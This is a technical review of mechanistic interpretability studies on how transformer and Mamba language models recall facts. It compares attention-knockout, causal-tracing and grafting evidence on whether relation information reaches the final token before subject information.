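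Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, approached the question by asking which inputs a head's output fails to distinguish. For a head output $z$, they look for all inputs $x$ that produce nearly the same output:

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

The function $f$ gives the head's output for an input, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The output contains the information that these inputs have in common. If they all mention Czech subjects but contain different questions, the head has passed on "Czech" and nothing about the relation. It is impossible to search all possible texts, so the researchers trained a second language model to propose candidates and checked each one's distance in the original model.

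They applied the method to 25 heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer model that Geva and colleagues used. Six heads passed on almost only relation information, five almost always passed on subject information, and the remaining 14 varied with the prompt. The heads usually took the subject's best-known attribute, whether or not the prompt was about that attribute. When the question was who owned a product, one head passed on something like "related to audio". For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head passed on his profession and another his Austrian background.

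Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence of relation queries in these heads, so they reinterpret the extraction events. Geva and colleagues examined the attention update of a whole layer, which sums the outputs of all its heads. Layers 29 and 33 each contain one relation-only head and one subject-only head. The top token of such a layer's update can therefore be the requested attribute even though no single head selected it.

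This is good evidence that heads pass on unrequested attributes, but weaker evidence on whether they do so equally strongly for every relation. The study used cosine distance, which compares the direction of two outputs but not their size. A relation query changes the attention weight, which mainly changes the size of what the head takes from the subject. A head that passed on "soccer" at full strength for one question and at a fifth of that strength for another could therefore look the same. Huang and colleagues note that querying could still happen elsewhere in the model, outside the 25 heads.

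The six relation-only heads are in layers 24 to 33, with an average of about 28, and the five subject-only heads are in layers 29 to 37, with an average of about 32. So the relation tends to arrive slightly earlier even among heads that seem to work by addition. Eleven heads chosen from the upper half of one model are too few to establish an order, but they illustrate how the relation could arrive first without being used to form a query.

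The most recent evidence is more favourable to the query account. Niwa and colleagues used prompts containing a year, a subject and a relation, and measured how attention to the last subject token was distributed across the heads of each layer. Changing the relation altered this distribution far more than changing only the year did. They then identified the heads whose attention depended most on the relation and removed the information these heads took from the subject. They report that the heads causally support the correct prediction.

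Even this result does not strictly require the relation to arrive first. Softmax makes the subject's attention weight depend on the scores of the other positions too. If a new relation word scores higher than the one it replaces, the subject loses weight even when the final token's query is unchanged. The relation would then control how much the head reads from the subject without having entered the final token's state first. Niwa and colleagues show that the relation influences how the subject is read, which a purely additive account leaves out, but an early relation stage is only one possible cause.

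### Subject information in the relation words

Both accounts, in their simplest form, assume that the relation words supply the relation and the subject words supply the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found an exception in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model of the same family. Head 6 of layer 26 (L26H6) attended only to the relation words but still picked out the correct sport, basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham.

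Their explanation is that earlier heads had already moved facts about the player to the word "sport", where L26H6 read them. They tested this by cutting all attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens. The head then raised the scores of the same set of sports for every player and no longer favoured the correct one. In the smaller Pythia-2.8B, relation heads generally did not favour the correct answer even without this intervention, and they suggest that larger models may use more sophisticated circuits.

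They also looked for this kind of transfer in the smaller model's mixed heads, but the results were less convincing. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, cutting attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject lowered the correct answer in the ranking of scores from the relation tokens by 167 places on average, but the median change was two places. Nearly all of the average drop comes from a single head on the Taj Mahal prompt, where the correct answer fell from around rank 22,600 to around 25,500, too low to matter in either case.

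*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives an extreme theoretical construction in which the whole extraction happens at the relation token. The state at that token first receives the subject's answers to every possible relation. Each following layer checks one binary digit of the relation's index and removes the answers that do not match. With eight relations, three layers of filtering leave a single answer. If a real model did this at a relation word in the middle of a prompt, the final token could get the answer from that word without querying the subject.

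Blocking the final token's attention to a relation word may therefore remove subject information too. If blocking the relation in early layers hurts prediction, it is still fairly safe to attribute the drop to lost relation information, because the relation word has had few layers in which to collect subject facts. A drop in the upper layers could come from losing relation information, subject information, or both. Subject information may also first reach the final token at a different depth from the one where blocking the subject tokens hurts most.

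For GPT-2, the test with early-layer states suggests that this indirect route is usually unnecessary. The layer 1 states of the relation words can contain little of the information that later layers add to the subject, yet extraction still succeeded with them in 59% of prompts. The L26H6 result shows that the route exists in at least one larger model, but that result covers only one head and one type of question.

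### Facts that the final token supplies itself

In both the query account and the additive account, attention reads facts about the subject from its enriched state. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found that a model can sometimes answer when the fact is missing from that state. They fine-tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on film facts, most of them invented, and tested them on prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They processed some tokens of the prompt with the fine-tuned weights and the rest with the original weights, which contain none of the new facts.

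Grafting changes the computation that the model performs on the incoming state but, unlike activation patching, leaves the state itself unchanged. It can therefore show whether a position adds new information or just passes on what it received. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's top five predictions.

Grafting fine-tuned weights into the original model at selected token positions revealed two pathways. In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name was enough, because they added the new fact to the name's state and the original weights at the final token could extract it. In other cases, using the fine-tuned weights only at the final token was enough, even though the original model had processed the name and could not have added the new fact to its state. Grafting at both positions restored nearly the full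 performance, while grafting at every position except these two left accuracy near zero.

The final-token pathway was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Its main parts were the matrix that writes the attention heads' output into the state and the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the model. According to a summary by Nief, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3 with the feed-forward networks alone. The attention sublayers also needed to have learned the form of the task, but not the specific fact.

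The pathway through the name fits the first and last steps of the three-step account, but subject heads that ignore the relation would explain it equally well. The final-token pathway fits neither account closely. Attention apparently carries the subject's identity to the final token, and the late feed-forward networks then produce the answer. These networks presumably also need the relation to produce a co-star rather than a film title, but the subject and relation could arrive in either order, as long as both are present by the time the networks run.

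GPT-2 XL also differed from the other models when every position except the final token had fine-tuned weights, with accuracy well above their near-zero level. Nief and colleagues suspect that tokens between the name and the end of the prompt can extract the answer and pass it on, which would be another case of subject information travelling through relation words. This is hard to reconcile with the early-layer test on the same model, unless newly trained facts take a different route from those learned in pretraining.

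The grafting experiments provide little evidence about how a relation selects among a subject's attributes, because their main prompts always ask for a co-star. A model that answered every question about an actor with a co-star's name would pass the same test. Repeating the experiments with several relations for each actor would show whether the late networks use the relation at all, and delaying the relation's arrival at the final token would show how late it can arrive and still be used.

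## Attention blocking across GPT-2 sizes, Llama 3, Mistral and Mamba

The attention-blocking evidence from Geva and colleagues covers two GPT-style models. Endy and colleagues, in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the experiment in three sizes of GPT-2, three versions of Llama 3, two versions of Mistral, and several Mamba models, which have no attention in the usual sense. Blocking the subject somewhat past the middle of the network hurt recall in every model. The early relation peak appeared in every size of GPT-2, but the Mamba models depended on the relation words only in later layers. It is unclear whether Llama 3 and Mistral have the early peak.

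### One set of prompts for every model

Endy and colleagues used 672 CounterFact prompts that all the compared models completed correctly. They blocked the final token from attending to the subject, the relation, the first token or itself, in windows of nine layers. Because the models all received the same prompts, differences in their results cannot come from the prompts, as they could in the original experiment.

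The drawback is that a fact even the weakest model knows is likely to be famous or easy to guess. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the knockouts for each model on all the prompts it answered correctly, whether or not the other models did, and the patterns hardly changed. However, these correct answers can also include lucky guesses.

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that the 48-layer GPT-2 answers correctly. In 510 of them, the model could have relied on a shallow cue, such as an Italian-sounding name in a question about citizenship. About 365 concerned subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

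They then built separate prompt sets for different kinds of prediction and repeated the knockouts in the same model, again with nine-layer windows. The losses below are relative drops in the probability of the model's prediction.

| Kind of prediction | Example | Loss from blocking the subject | Loss from blocking the other words in early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" (Singapore) | 80% | 15% to 45% |
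| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" (Ohio) | 40% | 50% |
| Shallow cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" (Ukraine) | Little or none | 20% |
| Ordinary text | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" (book) | 7% | 50% |

Saynova and colleagues conclude that exact recall does not support the early relation stage, because the relation words matter less there than Geva and colleagues reported. Their conclusion seems too strong. Their prompts all begin with the subject, so blocking attention to the relation never hid the first token. A loss of up to 45% without that distortion is good evidence that GPT-2 needs the relation words early.

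The last row of the table shows that blocking the early words harms predictions just as much in ordinary text, where there is no fact to recall. Part of the early "relation" peak may therefore reflect something general, such as the final token's dependence on the words just before it. Blocking the subject in these sentences hid the first token, yet the loss was only 7%. Hiding that token evidently does not damage every prediction, which complicates the first-position effect.

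### Knockout in a model without attention

Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text from left to right and keeps a running memory $s_t$ that each token updates:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's input and $y_t$ its output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old memory survives, $B_t$ what the token adds, and $C_t$ what the model takes out. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly turns the output into a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens:

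$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\,u_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$$

The number $M_{ij}$ acts as an attention weight, so Endy and colleagues set it to zero to stop position $i$ from receiving information from position $j$. For Mamba-2, they rewrote the layer to compute these weights explicitly.

Mamba has no softmax attention, so removing one weight leaves the others unchanged. GPT-2 showed a strong first-position effect at every size, but the Mamba models did not. This is the expected result if the effect comes largely from softmax redistributing attention, although the two designs differ in many other ways.

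However, the knockout leaves in place a short convolution that each Mamba layer applies before the state-space step, mixing every token with the few before it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final token can still receive information from "is owned" through this convolution. Information from the subject, which is farther away, depends more on the connection that the knockout blocks.

### Early relation words in GPT-2, late ones in Mamba

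Blocking subject information from reaching the final token in the late-intermediate layers markedly lowered the answer's probability in every model. For individual prompts, the Mamba models show a band of sensitivity around the subject tokens at roughly 70% of the depth, close to where Meng and colleagues found the strongest attention effect in GPT-2.

At 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2 depended strongly on the relation words in the very early layers and progressively less in later ones. The three models belong to one family, so their results are not fully independent, but they show that the order in which relation and subject information reach the final token in GPT-2 is not peculiar to the largest version.

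The first token is an unlikely cause of this early peak. Endy and colleagues report that in nearly all the transformers, hiding the first token did the most damage in the final layers. If the drop in the relation curve were due only to hiding the first token, it should also have been largest in the final layers.

Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba (a 7-billion-parameter model using the Mamba-1 design) depended significantly on the relation words only in the later layers. So by this measurement, relation information does not reach the final token before subject information in Mamba models.

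In Mamba-1's late layers, though, blocking the relation first lowered the answer's probability and then, a few layers further up, raised it sharply. Blocking the final token's access to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, no matter how low it had been before. Tests with one-layer windows traced this jump to the last layer.

A knockout that makes the model almost certain of the right answer is clearly doing something other than removing part of a fact. Endy and colleagues don't explain this jump. Until someone does, the late relation effect in Mamba-1 is weaker evidence than the same drop would be in GPT-2, because it occurs near the layers where the knockout causes the jump.

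### An earlier Mamba experiment with the opposite order

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, had already found that relation and subject information reach the final token in a GPT-like order in Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters. They considered it too difficult to block the connection between a single pair of tokens, because the convolution and a non-linear function after it mix the tokens before the state-space step. Instead, they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which kept that token's information from reaching any later token in the chosen layers.

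The experiment used 700 facts from six relations and windows of ten layers. Blocking the non-subject words in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject also lowered it in the earliest layers, where the model combines the parts of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48 of 64, around 70% of the depth. The relation words therefore mattered before the second subject stage, as in GPT-2.

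Both results can be right because the two interventions block different routes. Sen Sharma and colleagues cut every route out of a word, including the convolution and any detour through other words, while Endy and colleagues cut only the state-space connection to the final token. If relation information leaves its own words early and reaches the final token through the convolution or an intermediate word, only the first method will detect the early effect.

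The late relation effect therefore shows only that the direct state-space connection from the relation words to the final token matters late, not that Mamba processes the relation late. However, Sen Sharma and colleagues concede that their method cannot isolate what reaches the final token, since it also disturbs every position in between. Blocking the convolution and the state-space connection together, but only into the final token, would settle the question.

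Another experiment fits the idea that subject and relation information travel by different routes. Each Mamba layer consists of many channels, and in some of them the memory of earlier tokens fades much faster than in others. Endy and colleagues sorted the channels by this rate and blocked the slowest-fading third and the fastest-fading third separately. Blocking subject information in the slow channels reduced recall about as much as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fast channels had almost no effect. Blocking relation information had similar effects in the two groups. Relation words are often close to the final token, so a short memory may be enough to carry their information there.

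### Llama 3 and Mistral

The researchers added Llama 3 and Mistral to check whether GPT-2 differs from Mamba because it is a transformer or because it is GPT-2. They list three features that the transformers share:

- Blocking the subject hurts most in the late-intermediate layers.
- Blocking the final token's attention to itself matters little.
- Nearly all the models show a first-position effect, which is strongest in the final layers.

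The second feature is unsurprising because a transformer's hidden state is a running sum, so the final token keeps its own state even when it cannot attend to itself.

The list does not include an early relation peak, although the researchers also blocked the relation words in these models. Elsewhere they write that all the transformers share a pattern distinct from Mamba's, which could be taken to include the relation. But when comparing GPT-2 with Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, they call the strong early dependence on relation words "unique to GPT-2". They give no depth or size for the relation effect in Llama 3 or Mistral.

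The comparison therefore extends the late subject stage to the newer Llama 3 and Mistral families, but it does not establish an early relation stage in them. It therefore cannot confirm that relation information reaches their final token before subject information does.

### What counts as the first position

Even a clear relation curve for Llama 3 would be hard to compare with GPT-2's, because the first position may not hold the same kind of token. GPT-2's tokenizer normally adds nothing before the text, so the first token is a word of the prompt. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and Mistral normally add a beginning-of-sequence token. *LayerCake* (2025) examines a 32-layer model in which such a token receives strong attention in nearly every layer.

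If the marker is missing, that attention goes to other tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) shows this with a text whose first token is "Summer". The attention gathers on "Summer" in Llama 3 8B, and on both "Summer" and the first full stop in Mistral 7B. A second token with little bearing on the fact can therefore attract heavy attention in Mistral 7B.

Whether a knockout hides the heavily attended first token then depends on the tokenizer and on how the researchers group the tokens:

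| Prompt opens with | No marker | Marker kept apart from both groups | Marker counted as a non-subject token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The subject knockout hides it | Neither knockout hides it | The relation knockout hides it |
| Relation | The relation knockout hides it | Neither knockout hides it | The relation knockout hides it |

The middle arrangement is the best because it separates the first-position effect from both the subject and the relation. The arrangement on the right is the worst, and researchers can easily create it by accident. If they count every non-subject token as part of the relation, as Geva and colleagues did, the marker is always in the relation group.

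Including the first-token marker in the relation group could considerably distort the apparent order in which relation and subject information arrive. Hiding the first token does the most damage in the final layers, so the group would show a large late drop that could obscure a real early peak. Removing the marker would make the early peak easier to see.

Endy and colleagues do not say whether their Llama 3 and Mistral prompts began with a marker, or whether they left the first token out of the subject and relation groups when they blocked it separately. Comparing the relation effect in these models with GPT-2's would require both details.

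### Model size and window width

The researchers used nine-layer windows in their main comparison, so the windows covered very different shares of the models:

| Models | Layers | Share of the network in one window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 355M, Mamba-1 130M, Mamba-2 130M | 24 | 37.5% |
| GPT-2 774M | 36 | 25% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Mamba-1 1.4B, Mamba-2 1.3B | 48 | 19% |
| Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B | 64 | 14% |

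The smallest models had much larger losses than the others. Each knockout also removed a larger part of their network's communication, so the larger losses do not necessarily mean that small models depend more on direct access to the subject or the relation. Endy and colleagues attribute the difference to the window and recommend narrower windows for small models.

Wide windows also blur the depth of an effect. Suppose only one layer matters, at 58% of the depth. In a 24-layer model this is layer 14, and every nine-layer window that starts between layers 6 and 14 contains it. The curves plot each result at the first layer of its window, so the drop would stretch from 25% to 58% of the depth. In a 64-layer model, it would stretch only from 45% to 58%. The effect would seem to begin much earlier in the smaller model even though the critical layer is at the same relative depth.

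In the smallest GPT-2, the first window covers layers 1 to 9, more than a third of the network, so the experiment cannot distinguish an early relation stage in the first two layers from one in layers 7 to 9. The newer curves plot each result at the first layer of its window, while Geva and colleagues plotted it at the centre. The same nine-layer window in the largest GPT-2 therefore appears four layers lower, or 8% of the depth, in the newer curves than in theirs.

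Endy and colleagues also varied the window from 1 to 15 layers. Wider windows produced larger, smoother drops, while narrow windows produced short, sharp drops. The critical region for the subject stayed in the late-intermediate layers. With narrower windows, the small Mamba models looked more like the large ones. A fairer comparison of sizes would block the same share of layers in each model instead of the same number, for instance 3 of 24, 6 of 48 and 8 of 64.

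The results with narrow windows may also help explain why blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 had no significant effect in the original experiment. In individual prompts, Endy and colleagues found that GPT-2's dependence on the first token was barely detectable with a one-layer window and grew as the window widened. This fits the suspicion that wider windows did more damage in the original experiment partly because they blocked attention to the first token in more layers. Saynova and colleagues used prompts that begin with the subject, which avoids this problem, and still found an early loss, but they tested only nine-layer windows.

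### Larger models and Qwen

No experiment with separate knockouts of the subject and the relation appears to exist for models above 10 billion parameters. Saynova and colleagues studied Llama 2 13B with causal tracing but added noise only to the subject, so their results do not show when the relation matters.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran the closest attention-blocking experiment in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", in models including Pythia 12B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. They blocked the final token's attention to the last token of the inner question ("Imagine" in this example) in windows of seven layers and checked whether the model's answer changed.

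Biran and colleagues combined this knockout with two methods of decoding hidden states. On average over the questions that each model answered correctly, they first detected information moving from "Imagine", or the equivalent word in other questions, to the final token at layer 29 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 15 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, a little over a third of the way through each model. But "Imagine" comes after both relations in the prompt, so its state may contain "spouse" and "performer" as well as John Lennon. They did not block the relation words separately, and they acknowledge not accounting for how relations enter the process.

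*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examines subject enrichment, an earlier step of recall, in 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers removed either the attention updates or the MLP updates at the last subject token in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked output tokens were related to the subject. In GPT-2 XL and most Llama models, removing the early MLP updates reduced this count most. In most Qwen models, removing the early attention updates also caused a large drop. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention too, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The researchers could not attribute the differences to any single factor among MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size. The experiment did not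 measure when information reaches the final token, so Qwen models could build up their subject states differently and still receive the relation there before the answer. Only a test at the final token, such as activation patching, can show whether they do.

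## Noising and restoring subject and relation words in Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-2

Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, can test whether relation or subject information reaches the final token first without blocking attention. It damages some words of the prompt and then looks for hidden states that repair the answer when restored. Damaging the subject in one run and the relation in another shows from which layer the final token's state contains enough information about each to help. Wang, Whyte and Xu did this for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*. In both models, the relation had an effect at lower layers than the subject. Studies that damaged the relation words in GPT-2 XL provide weaker evidence about timing, because the final token is often a relation word.

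### How causal tracing works

With the prompt "Given France, the capital of this country is", tracing the subject takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt and answers "Paris". The experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embedding of "France" before the first layer, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
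3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but overwrites one hidden state, at one position and one layer, with its saved clean value. The layers above then run as usual.

If the restored state brings "Paris" back, it contains something that the noise destroyed. Wang and colleagues call the size of this recovery the mediating effect. For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a noised subject $s^*$, it is

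$$\mathrm{ME}(s) = P^{\text{restored}}(s^*, r) - P(s^*, r)$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. Suppose that noise on "France" lowers this probability from 0.60 to 0.10, and that restoring the final token's state at layer 20 raises it to 0.45. The mediating effect of that state is then 0.35.

To trace the relation, the experimenter leaves "France" intact and adds the noise to "capital":

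$$\mathrm{ME}(r) = P^{\text{restored}}(s, r^*) - P(s, r^*)$$

A restored run is a form of activation patching, with the clean prompt as the donor and the noised prompt as the receiver. As with other patches of the final token, both effects start at zero if the noise does not touch that token's own embedding, and both are complete at the top layer. The evidence about timing is therefore the layer at which each effect begins to rise. Causal tracing also does not change the attention mask, so it avoids the rescaling of attention weights that complicates knockouts.

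The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues used a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings and repeated each prompt with ten noise samples. Noise a third as strong degraded the answers so little that there was hardly anything to restore.

### Three stages in Mistral and Llama 2

Wang and colleagues used about 3,500 subject-object pairs from 22 relations, keeping only facts that the model completed correctly. Their template was "Given [subject], the [relation] of this one is", and their examples replace "one" with a suitable noun such as "country" or "food". This wording suits the experiment because the first word is always "Given", so the noise never falls on it, and the final "is" gives no information about which relation the prompt asks for.

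They divided the layers into three stages by what restoring the final token's state could repair. Both models have 32 layers, which the paper numbers from 0 here.

| Effect of restoring the final token | Mistral-7B-instruct | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Layers 0–3 | Layers 0–8 |
| Repairs a noised relation only | Layers 4–15 | Layers 9–15 |
| Repairs a noised relation or a noised subject | Layers 16–31 | Layers 16–31 |

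The relation's effect begins before the subject's in both Mistral and Llama 2. The subject's effect begins halfway through the layers of both models, while the relation's begins an eighth of the way through Mistral and more than a quarter of the way through Llama 2. The gap is twelve layers in Mistral and seven in Llama 2.

In the middle stage, layers 4 to 15 of Mistral, restoring the final token's clean state helps the model recover the answer when "capital" is noised but not when "France" is noised. The final token's state in these layers therefore contains usable information about the relation and little or none about the country.

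The last stage is harder to interpret because, once the final token's state contains "Paris", restoring it repairs the answer whether the noise damaged the subject or the relation. Relation and subject effects at layer 25 can therefore appear even if the state no longer represents the relation or France separately from the answer.

These stages describe averages, and some relations have far more data than others. In Mistral, two relations (a person's language and a landmark's country) supply 43% of the pairs, while the colour of a food has only 15 pairs. If the average gives each pair equal weight, those two relations largely determine it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that causal traces are less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported, and that many individual facts depart from the average pattern. Individual prompts may similarly depart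 from the three stages described here.

Wang and colleagues also decoded some of Mistral's final-token states with the logit lens. For the capital of France, the top tokens at layer 2 were meaningless. "City" ranked second at layer 7 and first at layer 16. "Paris" was not yet in the top twenty at layer 16, but ranked first by layer 27. For the colour of a banana, "yellow" already ranked first at layer 16, where the subject's effect begins.

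### Transplanting the final token's states

A noised prompt is an artificial input, so a test with two intact prompts is a useful check. Wang and colleagues run transplants between prompts that differ in both subject and relation. A typical donor is "Given milk, the color of this food is", and one of its receivers is "Given blueberry, the taste of this food is". If the receiver's answer becomes "blue", only the relation was transferred, while "white" is the donor's own answer.

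They copied all of the final token's states from the first layer up to a chosen end point, then moved the end point up the network. For predicting the next token, this is equivalent to replacing only the final token's state at the end point. If the end point is layer $k$, the layer above it uses only the states from layer $k$. The final token's state $x_N^k$ comes from the donor regardless of what was copied below it, and the other states are the receiver's own, because earlier positions cannot attend to the final token. The lower copies would matter only for later words of a longer answer, since those words can attend to the final token's states in every layer. The experiment is therefore comparable to the single-layer patches that Agarwal later used to measure when subject and relation information reach the final token.

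For each of ten relations, Wang and colleagues took eleven subjects, used one in the donor and the other ten in receivers, and repeated this with different donors. Layer numbers in these results start at 1.

| End point of the transplant | Capitals: donor's relation, receiver's subject | Capitals: donor's own answer | Ten relations: donor's relation, receiver's subject | Ten relations: donor's own answer |
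|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Layers 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% | 2.1–8.3% | 0% |
| Layers 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% | 82.3–91.3% | 2.9–8.5% |
| Layers 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% | 2.4–6.3% | 87.3–97.5% |

The relation thus begins to transfer reliably at around layer 9 and the donor's answer at around layer 18, a gap of nine layers or 28% of the depth. If the percentages average over all the end points in a range, the changes must be abrupt, because a rate of 88.3% over nine end points corresponds to roughly eight successes in nine. The ranges fit the changes so closely that the researchers probably chose them after seeing the curves. That would not affect the order of the two changes, but it would make the boundaries look sharper than they may be for a new set of prompts.

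Mistral's relation effect in causal tracing begins at layer 5 and its subject effect at layer 17, counting layers from 1. The subject layer is within one layer of the transplant result, but the relation layer is about four layers earlier. One likely reason is that a transplanted state faces more competition than a restored one. In a restored run, the receiver's relation word is noise, so even a weak trace of the relation can help. In a transplant, the receiver's relation word, "taste", is intact, and the final token can still attend to it in later layers. A transplant at layer 6 could therefore carry "color" into the receiver, where it is then lost.

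The same reasoning strengthens the result for the subject. With "France" noised, even a weak trace of France in the final token's state should have produced a mediating effect, yet none appeared before layer 17. So the subject's late control over the output is unlikely to be only the result of the receiver's subject overriding information that arrived much earlier.

This comparison assumes that the transplants used Mistral, which the paper does not say. The first range, layers 1 to 4, matches Mistral's initial stage. Llama 2's relation effect begins at layer 10 by this count, so the relation figures would nearly agree if the transplants used Llama 2.

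Some of the receivers also made the relation easier to transfer. For example, "Given banana, the height of this food is" has no settled answer to compete with "yellow". Wang and colleagues consider the receiver's relation unimportant because the transplant replaces it, but at layer 9 the final token can still attend to "height". Transfer between two ordinary questions might therefore begin at a higher layer. The model does not answer "yellow" to the height question by default, however, since transplants that ended in layers 1 to 4 never produced the combined answer.

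A further test, on Mistral and Llama 2, removed the competing question. The prompt was just "Given France," and at the comma the researchers inserted final-token states for "capital" taken from the relation-only layers. For most relations, the models answered about as accurately as with the full prompt, although company CEOs and the constellations of stars were exceptions. States from these layers can therefore supply the relation even when the prompt has no relation words, while the subject still comes from the prompt.

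### Other word orders and grammatical questions

The main template puts the subject first and the relation near the end. Wang and colleagues also traced two templates with the opposite order, "Tell me that the [relation] of [subject] is" and "If I want to know the [relation] of [subject], the answer is". The relation's effect still appeared before the subject's, but the gap was less clear. They suspect a bias in how attention treats different positions.

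Another possible reason is that when the relation comes first, noise on it also spreads to the state at "France", because that position can attend to "capital". Restoring the final token's state doesn't repair the state at "France", so later layers must extract the answer from a corrupted subject. This could make the relation's effect look weaker or later than it really is.

The new templates also drop the phrase "this country", which refers back to the subject. In the original wording, some of the information about France may move to "country" first and reach "is" from there, which would delay its arrival and widen the gap. Keeping the phrase while changing the word order would distinguish the effect of the phrase from that of the word order. Until that is tested, the twelve-layer gap in Mistral can be claimed for only one template.

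The order reversed for grammatical questions. When the model had to give the past tense or comparative of a word, the subject had an obvious effect from the first layer, while the relation's effect grew gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks only involve applying fixed rules, so the model does not need many layers to work out what a word means. This fits the possibility that a model moves each kind of information as soon as it is usable, since "walk" needs far less processing than "France" before the model can use it to answer.

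However, an effect at the first layer is suspiciously early. It could also arise if some prompts ended with the subject word, because restoring the final token would then just remove the noise added to that token. The GPT-2 studies have the same problem with the relation.

### When the last relation word is the final token

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL with noise only on the relation words. They counted every word outside the subject as part of the relation, so in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", they added noise to "The mother tongue language of" and "is". They restored the outputs of the MLP or attention sublayers, ten layers at a time.

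Restoration raised the answer's probability almost exclusively at the last relation token, by 2.23 percentage points averaged over layers, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. The result was similar in GPT-J, at 3.15 points compared with at most 0.06. In Llama 2 7B the effect was only 0.06 points, compared with 0.02 elsewhere, so the claim that this model follows the same trend depends on very small numbers. The noise may have been too weak for Llama 2's embeddings.

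Liu and colleagues conclude that the model processes the relation mainly at the relation's last token, from the early layers to the middle-late ones. They also note that this token is the last token of the input, which changes what the experiment can show about timing.

Noise on "is" damages the final token directly, so restoring that token's early activations can help by undoing the damage, even if no information has yet arrived from "mother tongue". The relation's effect can therefore start above zero, while the subject's effect must still start at zero because noise on the subject leaves the final token's embedding clean. Comparing the two would make relation information appear to arrive too early because of how the experiment is designed.

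Besides hiding the relation, the noise changes the final token's attention queries, so that token may fail to extract information from an intact subject. Some of the effect of restoration could therefore come from repairing this extraction.

The amount of relation information in the final token's embedding depends on the prompt's wording. Liu and colleagues' prompts include "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and "Hersekzade Ahmed Pasha is affiliated with the religion". In the first, the final token is "of", which reveals little about the relation, so the important part has to come from "citizen". In the second, the final token is "religion", whose embedding already indicates the type of answer, so little relation information has to move there from earlier tokens. An average over both kinds of prompt therefore does not measure when relation information reaches the final token.

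This problem affects the knockouts of Geva and colleagues less because, as Lu and colleagues note, the relation group in those knockouts excludes the final position. The early peak therefore reflects information from other words. When the last word already contains most of the relation, the peak can still come later than the point at which the relation is first available.

Liu and colleagues also measured for how many layers the relation keeps affecting the final token's state. For each relation, they collected 200 possible answers, such as languages or religions, from Wikidata and counted how many of the top 50 tokens decoded from the state were in that set. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose from the first layer to about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Removing the MLP updates at the final token lowered the share far more than removing the attention updates.

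This suggests that although attention may bring in "native speaker" early, the MLPs keep turning it into a list of languages until three quarters of the way up the model, well into the layers where the subject also matters. So "relation first" can describe when the relation and subject start to matter, but their processing overlaps.

But the measure cannot separate the relation from the answer. The set of 200 included the correct answer for 68% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, so part of the rise may come from the answer and its close competitors. Liu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.97 between the share of relation-related tokens and the rise of the correct answer across layers, but two quantities that both increase through most of a network will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

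Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, had run a similar experiment on GPT-2 XL with 1,207 statements from CounterFact. When they noised the relation, they found strong effects in three places: the late layers of the final token, the early layers of the relation tokens, and the middle attention layers of the last noised token. Every causal trace must show an effect at the final token near the top layers. The early effect at the relation tokens is also largely expected, since restoring a noised word soon after its embedding removes the noise before it spreads.

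The attention effect could be more informative about timing. Wei and colleagues measured it by restoring a clean state at the last noised token while freezing that token's attention updates at their corrupted values. Freezing made a clear difference in layers 10 to 20, or 21% to 42% of the depth. If the last noised token is the final token, attention in these layers may be bringing in the other relation words or reading the subject with a repaired query. If it is an earlier word, the model is still assembling the relation there and has not yet sent some of it to the final token.

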